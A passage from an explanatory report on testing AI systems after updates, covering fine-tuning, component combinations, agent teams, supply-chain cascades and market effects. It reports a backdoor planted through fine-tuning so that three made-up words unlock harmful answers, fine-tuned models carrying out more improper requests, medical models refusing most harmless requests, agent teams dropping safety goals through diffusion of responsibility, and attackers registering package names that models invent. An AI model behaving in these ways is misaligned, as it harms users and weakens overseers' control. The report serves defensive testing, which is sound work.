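The more strongly the upstream model enforced fairness, the worse the downstream trade-off between accuracy and fairness became. The upstream goal generally mattered more than the downstream one. For a simplified model, Hopkins and colleagues also proved that

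(εᵥ/εₚ) × C ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ × C′

Here εₚ and εᵥ measure how far the upstream and downstream models depart from the upstream fairness goal, and ηᵥ measures how far the downstream model departs from its own goal. The size of the weights learned in fine-tuning is ‖r‖, and C and C′ depend on the models and goals. Undoing the upstream goal increases εᵥ, which raises the lower limit. Pursuing the downstream goal reduces ηᵥ, which tends to lower the upper limit, so a developer who does both has less and less room between the two limits.

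Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against fairness, because any upstream choice can have such effects, including the choice to ignore fairness. The experiment used small classifiers and retrained only their last layer, so a developer who can retrain a whole model may have more freedom. Still, if the clinic's app must work equally well for patients who need an interpreter, its developer should fine-tune models from several suppliers before choosing one.

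### A retest for the clinic's app

A downstream developer can retest a changed model in six steps:

1. Save the original model and the exact version intended for release.
2. Run the same safety tests on both, with the same settings, in every language that users will speak.
3. Compare how well they do the task, how coherent their answers are, and how often they refuse harmless requests.
4. Score the answers with two different judges, and give both judges some answers to harmless requests as well.
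5. Have people read answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Repeat all of this after every retraining and every upstream update.

Standard safety prompts suit the clinic's app badly, because it turns whatever it hears into a note. Asked how to make a bomb, it might write, "Patient asks about explosives. Follow up in two weeks." Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the task. The app developer could script 1,000 visits in which the doctor dictates something improper, such as an examination that never took place, and 1,000 ordinary visits for comparison. Suppose it gets these results:

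| Check | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that omit or invent an allergy, out of 4,700 | 12 | 1 |
| Median perplexity | 14 | 15 |
| Ordinary requests refused, out of 1,000 | 25 | 8 |
| Improper requests carried out, according to judge A | 40 | 65 |
| Improper requests carried out, according to judge B | 30 | 46 |
| Ordinary requests that judge A flags | 10 | 20 |
| Improper requests carried out, according to doctors | 28 | 41 |

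Fine-tuning has made the app better at its job. One error in 4,700 notes is just enough to support the claim of at most one in a thousand, and the notes are still coherent. But both judges flag more cases of the app carrying out improper requests. Judge A also flags more ordinary notes than before, so the new style probably accounts for some of its increase. The doctors' count rises by 13, about half as much as judge A's.

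To see whether 13 could be chance, the developer looks only at requests where the doctors' verdict changed. If b answers became harmful, c stopped being harmful and there were n requests, the change and its approximate 95 percent margin are

(b − c)/n ± 2√(b + c)/n

With b = 21 and c = 8, the increase is 1.3 percentage points, give or take 1.1, so the app has probably become somewhat less safe.

Reading all 2,000 answers would take about 17 hours at half a minute each. It is faster to read every pair of answers on which the judge's verdict changed and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did for two of their readers.

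The developer might now retrain the app with some refusals mixed in. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals to the training data, each repeated five times, the flagged rate in Korean was about 6 percent instead of 15 to 19. But the model refused about 15 percent of harmless English requests, compared with 9.6 percent before any fine-tuning. Simpler fixes can also make a model refuse too much. When Nakao and Takemoto reminded one medical model in its instructions to behave responsibly, it refused 96 percent of harmless requests, up from 7 percent. The developer therefore has to repeat the whole set of checks after any repair.

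When the supplier updates its model, the developer should compare the old and new originals and the fine-tuned version of each. If the new original carries out 20 improper requests instead of 28, but its fine-tuned version carries out 60 instead of 41, the supplier could truthfully say its model is safer even though the clinic's app has become less safe.

### Who can test what

The supplier can do some of this work in advance. It can fine-tune its own model on typical harmless datasets in several languages, repeat each run with different seeds, compress the resulting models, and publish how much safety varied. It can also strengthen safety in the weakest categories. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning consistently damaged safety more in some categories, including malware and fraud. The supplier could also build Wang and colleagues' method into its fine-tuning service, to score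 each training example by how far it pushes a model in a dangerous direction.

A supplier that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can add safety examples to every customer's data and test the resulting model before making it available. If the supplier releases the model's weights instead, it can require such tests in the license but can do little to enforce them, and it cannot recall the model.

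Only the app developer can test the version that doctors will use, which includes the hospitals' data, in the clinic's languages and on its kinds of visit. The developer also has to test how the model works with the app's tools, memory and instructions.

Even a careful retest can miss harmful behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three made-up words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of harmful requests without those words and 63.3 percent of those with them. A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger would have no reason to try those words, so the developer also needs to know who trained the model and on what data.

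## Testing combinations of components

A retest of the fine-tuned model covers only one part of the clinic's app. The filter and the records tool change too, and two changes that are each safe can cause harm together. Testers can look for such compositional failures, but they usually can't try every combination because there are too many.

### A minimal example

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls access to bank accounts. Its rule is that members of a group may use the group's accounts. An update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to its memory adds a bank account. Neither update alone lets Bob use the new account, because the first doesn't make the account available and the second doesn't put him in the group. With both updates, he can use it, though nobody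 decided that he should.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the pattern as a theorem. Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities, with rules under which some capabilities produce others. A set is safe if the rules never lead from it to a forbidden capability. The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while the two combined are not. The proof needs three capabilities and one rule:

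u₁ and u₂ together produce f

Here f is forbidden. Neither a component with only u₁ nor one with only u₂ can produce f, but a system with both components can. In the bank example, u₁ is Bob's membership, u₂ is the new account and f is Bob's access to that account.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem proves that testing components separately cannot guarantee that the combined system is safe, but it does not prove that failures are common. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and found that 42.6 percent included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This isn't a rate of harm, because such steps can be harmless. Booking a flight, for example, may require both a price and a visa check.

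In Spera's model, removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe, but removing a component from a real product can, because some components, such as filters, are safeguards. The app developer therefore also has to test what happens when the filter is missing or not running.

### Updates that fail only together

Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in agents that improve themselves. These agents save lessons from past tasks, rewrite their own instructions and add tools, while the underlying model stays the same. The team generated the updates with existing methods and designed none of the updates to cause harm.

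For each pair of updates to different components, the team ran the same request on the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. It kept a pair only if the agent was safe without the updates and with either one alone, and if each update left it able to do its task. A kept pair counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible.

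The team also tested sets of three updates, each of which requires eight setups. It kept a set only if the agent was safe with each update alone and with every pair.

| Benchmark | Pairs safe separately | Failed together | Sets of three safe in all smaller combinations | Failed with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyze | – |
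| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A developer who tested each update alone would have approved all 43 failing pairs. Testing every pair as well would still have missed the 18 failures that occurred only with three updates combined.

These rates do not show how common the problem is in real products, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate. They used a single model, Qwen3-32B. For AgentDojo, they wrote 60 variants of one request to calculate a refund and combined them with only 11 updates, so the 22 failures may have just a few causes. For the other two benchmarks, they selected from the existing tasks. In Agent Security Bench, they gave each of ten agents a tool with serious consequences, such as one that authorizes medical treatment, and kept only tasks that did not need it.

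A chance failure can also look like an interaction. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of runs, regardless of which updates it has. Among pairs of updates that pass the first three runs, 10 percent will fail the fourth by chance. Checking the record of actions, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps rule this out, but a developer should also run each setup more than once.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) shows the value of repeating tests, although it measured performance and not safety. The researchers tried all 32 combinations of five agent components on a question-answering test. In the first round, tool use alone beat every combination that added other components to it. They then repeated 16 of the combinations ten times each. Tool use alone still beat all five components together, with an average score of 0.233 against 0.177, but its lead over several smaller combinations could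 have been due to chance.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a system has three components with n versions each. The number of combinations that involve at least two components is

3n² + n³

Three components with ten versions each can form 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three, or 1,300 combinations in all. Adding an eleventh version of one component creates 20 more pairs and 100 more sets of three. At 100 test runs per combination, testing that single update would take 12,000 runs. Five components with ten versions each can form 161,000 combinations of two or more components.

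The formula counts pairs separately because an agent's memory and tools can interact in a task that uses none of its saved procedures. The clinic's app always uses its model, filter and records tool together, so its developer needs to consider only the 1,000 full configurations, which is still far too many to test thoroughly.

### Testing every pair

Software testers have a standard way to reduce the number of tests. Suppose the app developer has an old and a new version of each component. There are eight full configurations, but four of them are enough to include every pair of versions:

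| Test | Model | Filter | Records tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | New |
| 4 | New | New | Old |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of old and new. But no test uses the new version of all three components, which is what the clinic would run after a full update. The developer should add that combination as a fifth test, or choose a different set of four tests that includes it.

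The savings grow with the number of versions. With ten versions of each component, 100 tests can cover every pair of versions found in the 1,000 possible configurations. The developer numbers the versions from 0 to 9 and tests each model with each filter. For model i and filter j, it uses the records tool whose number is the last digit of i + j. For example, model 7 and filter 5 are tested with records tool 2. Each model is then also tested with each records tool exactly once, as is each filter.

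If a failure needs one particular version of all three components, these 100 tests have only a one in ten chance of including the dangerous configuration. Whether that matters depends on how many failures need three components. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most software failures involve one or two factors, progressively fewer involve three, four or more, and nearly all involve at most six. NIST therefore considers testing pairs insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when very strong assurance is needed.

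*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that researchers now apply the method to language models as well. But NIST's pattern comes from conventional software, and *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a testing method for neural networks, treats the pattern as an assumption. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. On AgentDojo, sets of three failed almost as often as pairs, though on Agent Security Bench they failed only a third as often. These rates can't be compared directly with NIST's findings, which are shares of all failures.

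A language model may also fail only occasionally in a dangerous configuration, so running each configuration once is not enough. To support the claim that every configuration in the plan produces at most one bad note in a thousand, the app developer would need 3,000 notes from each, with no bad ones among them, or 300,000 in total.

Another option is to check combinations while the system is running. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a list of combinations of updates that might interact. When an agent is about to act on all the updates in one of these combinations, the monitor checks the action first. It let through 3 of the 43 pair failures, compared with 12 for a method that re-evaluates the whole agent after each update, and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action let through only one failure but added 81 to 140 seconds. The monitor checked actions against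 the same criteria that the benchmarks used to define a failure, so it would probably do worse in a product whose developer has not defined unsafe behavior as precisely.

### Cascades across suppliers

These methods require someone who knows which components are present and can change them. In an AI supply chain, often nobody can do this for the whole system. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how components alter one another's inputs and behavior, so that their effects build up along the chain. In their example of the workplace mental-health chatbot, an outside service classifies an employee's moment of stress, together with older messages from a database, as a crisis. This classification triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the server that runs the chatbot. An open-weight model then receives the plan and the messages and writes a therapeutic response to a case of burnout, and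 a formal report goes on file.

The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why each supplier could believe its own part worked. The classification company receives text that does describe exhaustion, and may not know that a database assembled it from several days of messages. The database supplier knows which messages it returned but not how the classifier labelled them. The model's developer may not know that the chatbot exists, because anyone can download the weights. The employer has the report, but may not know how much of the evidence came from the database.

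Neumann and Singh argue that such a case would be hard to explain with the usual audits. Even an audit of the finished chatbot might show that it files too many reports but not why. They recommend tracing how data changes at each point where components meet. Tracing is harder for agents that choose their tools during a task, because the chain may be different every time.

A tester with access to the components can use the four-setup comparison here too. The tester gives the classifier a neutral message, the employee's message alone, the older messages alone, and then the employee's message with the older ones. If only the last setup produces a crisis label, the combination caused it. The employer is probably best placed to arrange this, but it needs contracts that let it send test messages through every supplier's component and see the results.

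### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also be components of a larger system, and good behavior by one agent does not guarantee good behavior by a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported this for 12 tasks in two practical settings in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same job either to one Claude agent or to a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model.

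In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The job therefore tested which goal the agents would give up.

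The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the job was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another job.

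Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to test the assembled software, so they noticed fewer dangerous errors. They were also less likely to fix the errors they did notice, often because those errors lay outside an agent's assigned task. In a statistical analysis across all five models, these behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news job, where the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Another limitation is that the behaviors were counted by an AI model with access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgments with quotations.

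Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with the authority to change any file. The clinic's app similarly needs someone who is responsible for the assembled product and can delay an update from any supplier. But the study covered only Claude models, and its remedies may not work as well for others.

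The agents in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) examined agents that serve different people competing for the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a coordinator, one agent that acts for everyone, with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can communicate. The table shows some results for Claude Opus 5.

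| Setting and measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline: value of finished changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients booking at a full clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

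In the clinic scenarios, a test in which each patient gave all the facts in a single call could have hidden most of the problem. Under those conditions, separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.8 percent of the time, close to the coordinator's 96.8 percent. When the same kinds of facts arrived over two to five calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 56.9 percent, while the coordinator's was still 92.6 percent.

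More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents did better at the clinic when they could not message one another, perhaps because they could still share information through patient notes. Clearer instructions helped much more, raising the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

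In another setting, personal assistants placed group orders and made bookings. One user had a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. In nearly every run, someone sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honored the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in reruns without any change. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, although having a lead agent had helped the researchers who shared a computing budget. A remedy that works in one setting therefore needs to be tested again in another.

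Knowing exactly how each agent behaves is sometimes not enough to predict how a group of agents will perform. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents decided whether to send a job to one of two services or wait. In some groups, all the agents received the same random number, and in others, each agent received a different one. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups completed very different numbers of jobs, a difference that testing one agent at a time would have missed.

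### When separate tests are enough

Engineers often build large systems from separately tested parts. This works when the boundaries between the parts prevent harmful interactions. In Spera's model, combining two safe sets of capabilities is always safe if no rule needs capabilities from both. The bank could meet this condition by replacing its group rule with a list of which person may use which account. Adding Bob to a group would then give him no extra access, and a tester could check each entry on the list separately.

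When components must interact, their suppliers need to state what each one assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Two components fit together if one's guarantee meets the other's assumption. The clinic's filter was designed for public chat messages, so its supplier's test results do not cover medical notes. If the supplier had written down that assumption, the app developer would have known about the mismatch before any patient's note went through the filter.

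Such promises can also limit the failure rate of the whole system. If three components break their guarantees at rates of at most e₁, e₂ and e₃, the chance that at least one does so is at most

e₁ + e₂ + e₃

The chance that at least one component fails is no more than the sum of the components' failure rates, even if the failures are related. For three components with failure rates of one in 10,000, that limit is three in 10,000. But each rate has to hold for the inputs the component will receive in use, not just for its supplier's examples. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply low estimates of component failure, sometimes from the manufacturers, and then ignore the risk. Multiplying these three rates would give one in a trillion, but that is the chance that all three components fail at once, and only if their failures are independent.

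Isolation can give guarantees that do not depend on the model's good behavior. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that restricted information cannot influence results that are supposed to be independent of it. The guarantee covers every agent written in the language, including those that write and run their own code, but it does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

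A proof of this kind still depends on an accurate description of the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes agents that cannot break set limits, such as a budget. But a payment can be within the budget on record while the seller adds a hidden fee, so somebody has to check the outside services and access controls that the proof relies on. The paper proposes that suppliers ship guarantees with their modules, so that developers can combine them instead of starting from scratch.

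Developers can also verify safety properties separately and then combine them, so they can update one without rechecking the rest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that they mostly cover the order of an agent's actions and its use of tools. Few address collusion between agents or check whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine. At the clinic, the records tool could follow every rule and still put an accurate note in the wrong file because the app had supplied the wrong patient number.

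These methods suit permissions, budgets and file formats, which ordinary software can enforce. They are much less useful for deciding whether a message describes stress or a crisis, because nobody can write an exact rule for that. The app developer can still use them to reduce the number of combinations it has to test. If it can verify that every version of the records tool always copies notes unchanged, it only has to test their wording with 100 combinations of model and filter instead of 1,000 full configurations.

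## Tracing effects through other organizations and markets

Even if the app developer could test all 1,000 configurations of model, filter and records tool, its tests would end when the note reaches the patient's file. A system that works as intended can still affect outsiders in four ways:

- Many organizations rely on it, so they make the same mistakes and stop working at the same time.
- It creates more work than somebody else can handle.
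- Its output becomes another system's input.
- Its success raises demand for scarce goods.

### The same mistake everywhere

A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this helps only if the two employers make different mistakes. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 100 of every 100,000 qualified people. If they share one screening system, all three will reject 10,000. A test of average accuracy would not reveal the difference, because each employer's error rate is 10 percent in both cases.

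Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect as a ratio:

share of people whom every system fails / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ)

Here e₁ to eₖ are the error rates of the k systems. Independent mistakes would produce a ratio of 1, and the three employers with a shared system have a ratio of 100. In the team's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

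Buying from different companies does not fully solve the problem. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets and found that every available system failed on some of the same inputs. When a system improved, it did so mostly on inputs that a competitor already handled correctly, so people whom every system failed seldom benefited.

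Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The benchmark result does not show that real employers reject the same people, but the researchers found similar effects in a simulated hiring market.

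These results matter to the app developer if it buys a second model to check the first one's notes. Suppose each model makes mistakes on 50 of 1,000 visits. If the mistakes were independent, both models would fail on only two or three visits, and the checker could catch about 95 percent of the first model's errors. If both fail on 20, it can catch at most 60 percent. The developer can measure this overlap before release by running both models on the same visits and comparing their results for each one. An employer could do the same with two screening systems, but somebody would have to collect decisions from many employers to learn whether applicants can get a job anywhere.

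Outages can also affect many organizations at once. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update relied on 21 input values, but the installed software supplied only 20. Installing the update on a few ordinary computers first would have revealed the fault. An AI provider with as many dependent customers could cause similar disruption.

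A supplier's tests can't show how well its customers would cope with an outage. A clinic trying out an app could find out by switching it off for a morning during the trial. A contract with a second supplier may help less than it seems to. If two suppliers of equal size each run at 70 percent of capacity and one fails, the other will face demand equal to 140 percent of its capacity.

### More work than somebody can handle

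Delays can become long before a person or organization reaches full capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, work arrives at random at an average rate of λ jobs a week, and one worker can finish an average of μ. The average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

1 / (μ − λ) weeks

If a specialist can handle 20 referrals a week and 16 arrive, each referral takes about a quarter of a week on average from arrival to completion. With 19 arriving, the average rises to a week, and with 19.8, to five weeks. Just a few more referrals from the clinic's app may therefore make a busy specialist's patients wait much longer.

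Software flaws found by AI have put maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, in a similar position. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to its maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2:

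| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly from Anthropic to maintainers and may include false alarms.

The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic's 629. Its review found 217 findings marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software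 flaws.

The two counts suggest very different rates of patching. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, while Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813. But Anthropic's count of patched findings rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 reported in VulnCheck's previous review, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even at this faster rate, maintainers would need three to four years to patch the other 4,458 findings, although some of these won't need a patch.

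Suppose a team receives 100 valid reports of flaws a week and can fix 20. The backlog grows by 80 reports a week, which is four weeks of work. After ten weeks, 800 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 weeks if the team handles them in order. Finding flaws twice as fast would not increase the number fixed.

More reports could even lead to fewer fixes, because somebody has to assess each report. Suppose a team has 200 hours a week and receives 100 reports, each of which takes one hour to assess and nine to fix. If it takes 20 reports and ignores the rest, it can fix all 20. If it first assesses all 100, it has 100 hours left and can fix only 11. With 200 reports a week, assessing them would take all its time.

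The team can limit the danger by fixing the most serious flaws first, but it needs reliable severity ratings to do so. Garrity reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same findings. If a team can fix 20 of every 100 reports, a label that applies to more than 90 of them does little to help it choose which to fix.

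Curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, shows what this is like for maintainers. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), described receiving three or four security reports a week, and a team of seven spent hours or days assessing each one. By May 2026, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one a day, and the reports were longer and much better than before. During several days in October, about ten arrived daily, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. These reports come from many researchers using many AI tools, so Anthropic is responsible for only some of the load.

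On October 26, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes this will spread the work among more people, but concedes that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

Getting flaws fixed is a benefit to weigh against this burden. In October curl published fixes for 24 flaws in one release and made 55 patches to older versions, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws, so flaws that go unreported are still a risk.

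VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. It considers this evidence that the danger was overstated, but the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws in time. The number of serious flaws fixed before attackers use them would measure the benefit better than the number found or exploited, but nobody can observe the attacks that a patch prevented.

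AI might eventually clear the backlog by writing the patches too. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six complex, high-impact flaws. The models seldom closed every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else. Newer models may do better, but maintainers still have to check the patches.

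A test of how accurately a model finds flaws would not have revealed the backlog. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it covers only a sixth of all findings. Maintainers can judge reports very differently. According to VulnCheck, the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess.

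A trial with maintainers would have been more informative. Before expanding the program, Anthropic could have sent reports to 20 projects for two months, recorded how many hours each report took, and compared the number arriving with the number fixed. This would have shown roughly how many reports maintainers could handle.

Anthropic has since given some maintainers more control over the flow of vulnerability reports. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a scanner that sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. This avoids the delay caused by Anthropic's limited capacity to check findings, but leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves. Anthropic therefore says the service is intended for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

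### Output that becomes another system's input

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public repositories such as PyPI. A coding model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it. The next programmer or AI agent to follow the same advice will then install the attacker's code.

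*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this opportunity arises. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. The researchers then took some of the prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases, the same name came back every time. This repetition helps attackers, who can find out in advance which names a model is likely to recommend.

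These rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models in the study, and a coding agent can now look up a package before installing it. Anyone releasing a coding agent in late 2026 needs to measure its rate with the tools and instructions that customers will have.

In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people use software package names invented by AI models. Models often recommended installing huggingface-cli, but no package had that name, so Lanyado published an empty one under it. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Lanyado found installation instructions for it in a project by the Chinese company Alibaba. The package was harmless, but a malicious one could have spread the same way.

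Testing a model for invented package names before release takes fairly little effort. The developer has the model write code for thousands of ordinary requests, repeats each request several times, extracts the package names and compares them with the package library's list. But a listed package may still be unsafe, because an attacker may have registered its name the day before. The developer should therefore also compare the names with an older copy of the list and have someone examine any package added since.

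A model can recommend a nonexistent package to many people even if the test misses it. At 10 million coding sessions a day, a model that recommends the package in one of every 100,000 sessions will do so 100 times a day.

The clinic's notes can also become input to other organizations' software. An insurer's software might read the patient's file to set a premium, and a hospital's system might use it to decide whom to invite for screening. An invented allergy that a doctor would question could pass through both. Before release, the app developer can find out which organizations process the files automatically, send them notes about fictional patients with planted errors, and check which errors carry through to the results.

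### Demand for scarce goods

A successful AI product needs computing equipment, which can make that equipment scarcer and more expensive for everyone else. Memory chips are the main current example, because data centers, phones and personal computers all need them. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity.

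Part of the effect has already happened. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier. IDC attributes the fall to memory costs, but this is a judgment rather than an observation.

The figures for full years are forecasts. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports IDC's December forecast that shipments will fall by 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027. IDC expects manufacturers to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent and the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5 percent. Such forecasts can change quickly. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a 16.7 percent fall in shipments in 2026 and a 27.6 percent rise in the average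 price, to $581.

A rise in the average price can also overstate how much more the same phone costs. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap phones become a smaller part of the market, even if no price changes. IDC's figures imply that phones under $200 will fall from about 42 percent of shipments in 2025 to 19 percent in 2027.

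Suppose these phones cost $130 on average and all others cost $690, which roughly matches the average of $455 implied for 2025. If both prices stayed the same, the change in the mix of phones sold would alone raise the average to about $585, an increase of 29 percent. IDC's forecasts imply a total increase of about 50 percent. A buyer who can afford only a $130 phone and can no longer find one is worse off, even if its official price never changed.

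Nor do these figures show what any one AI release does to phone prices. In a simple market model, a small increase in demand raises the price by about

percentage increase in demand / (s + d)

When the price rises by 1 percent, suppliers increase production by s percent and buyers reduce their purchases by d percent. Suppose a new model increases AI's demand for memory by 1 percent. If AI takes half of the memory, total demand rises by 0.5 percent. If s is 0.1, because new factories take years to build, and d is 0.4, memory prices rise by 1 percent. If memory accounts for a fifth of a phone's price, a $585 phone then costs about $1.20 more.

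The values of s, d and the cost of memory are only illustrative, but they show why a test of one release could miss a shortage that all releases contribute to. A developer can still measure how much memory its system needs per user and multiply this by the expected number of users. No developer could foresee a shortage from its own estimate alone, but published estimates from several developers would help chipmakers and governments do so.

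### When AI orders the goods

Companies also use AI to forecast demand and order goods. These systems can turn a small change in sales into large swings in orders, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

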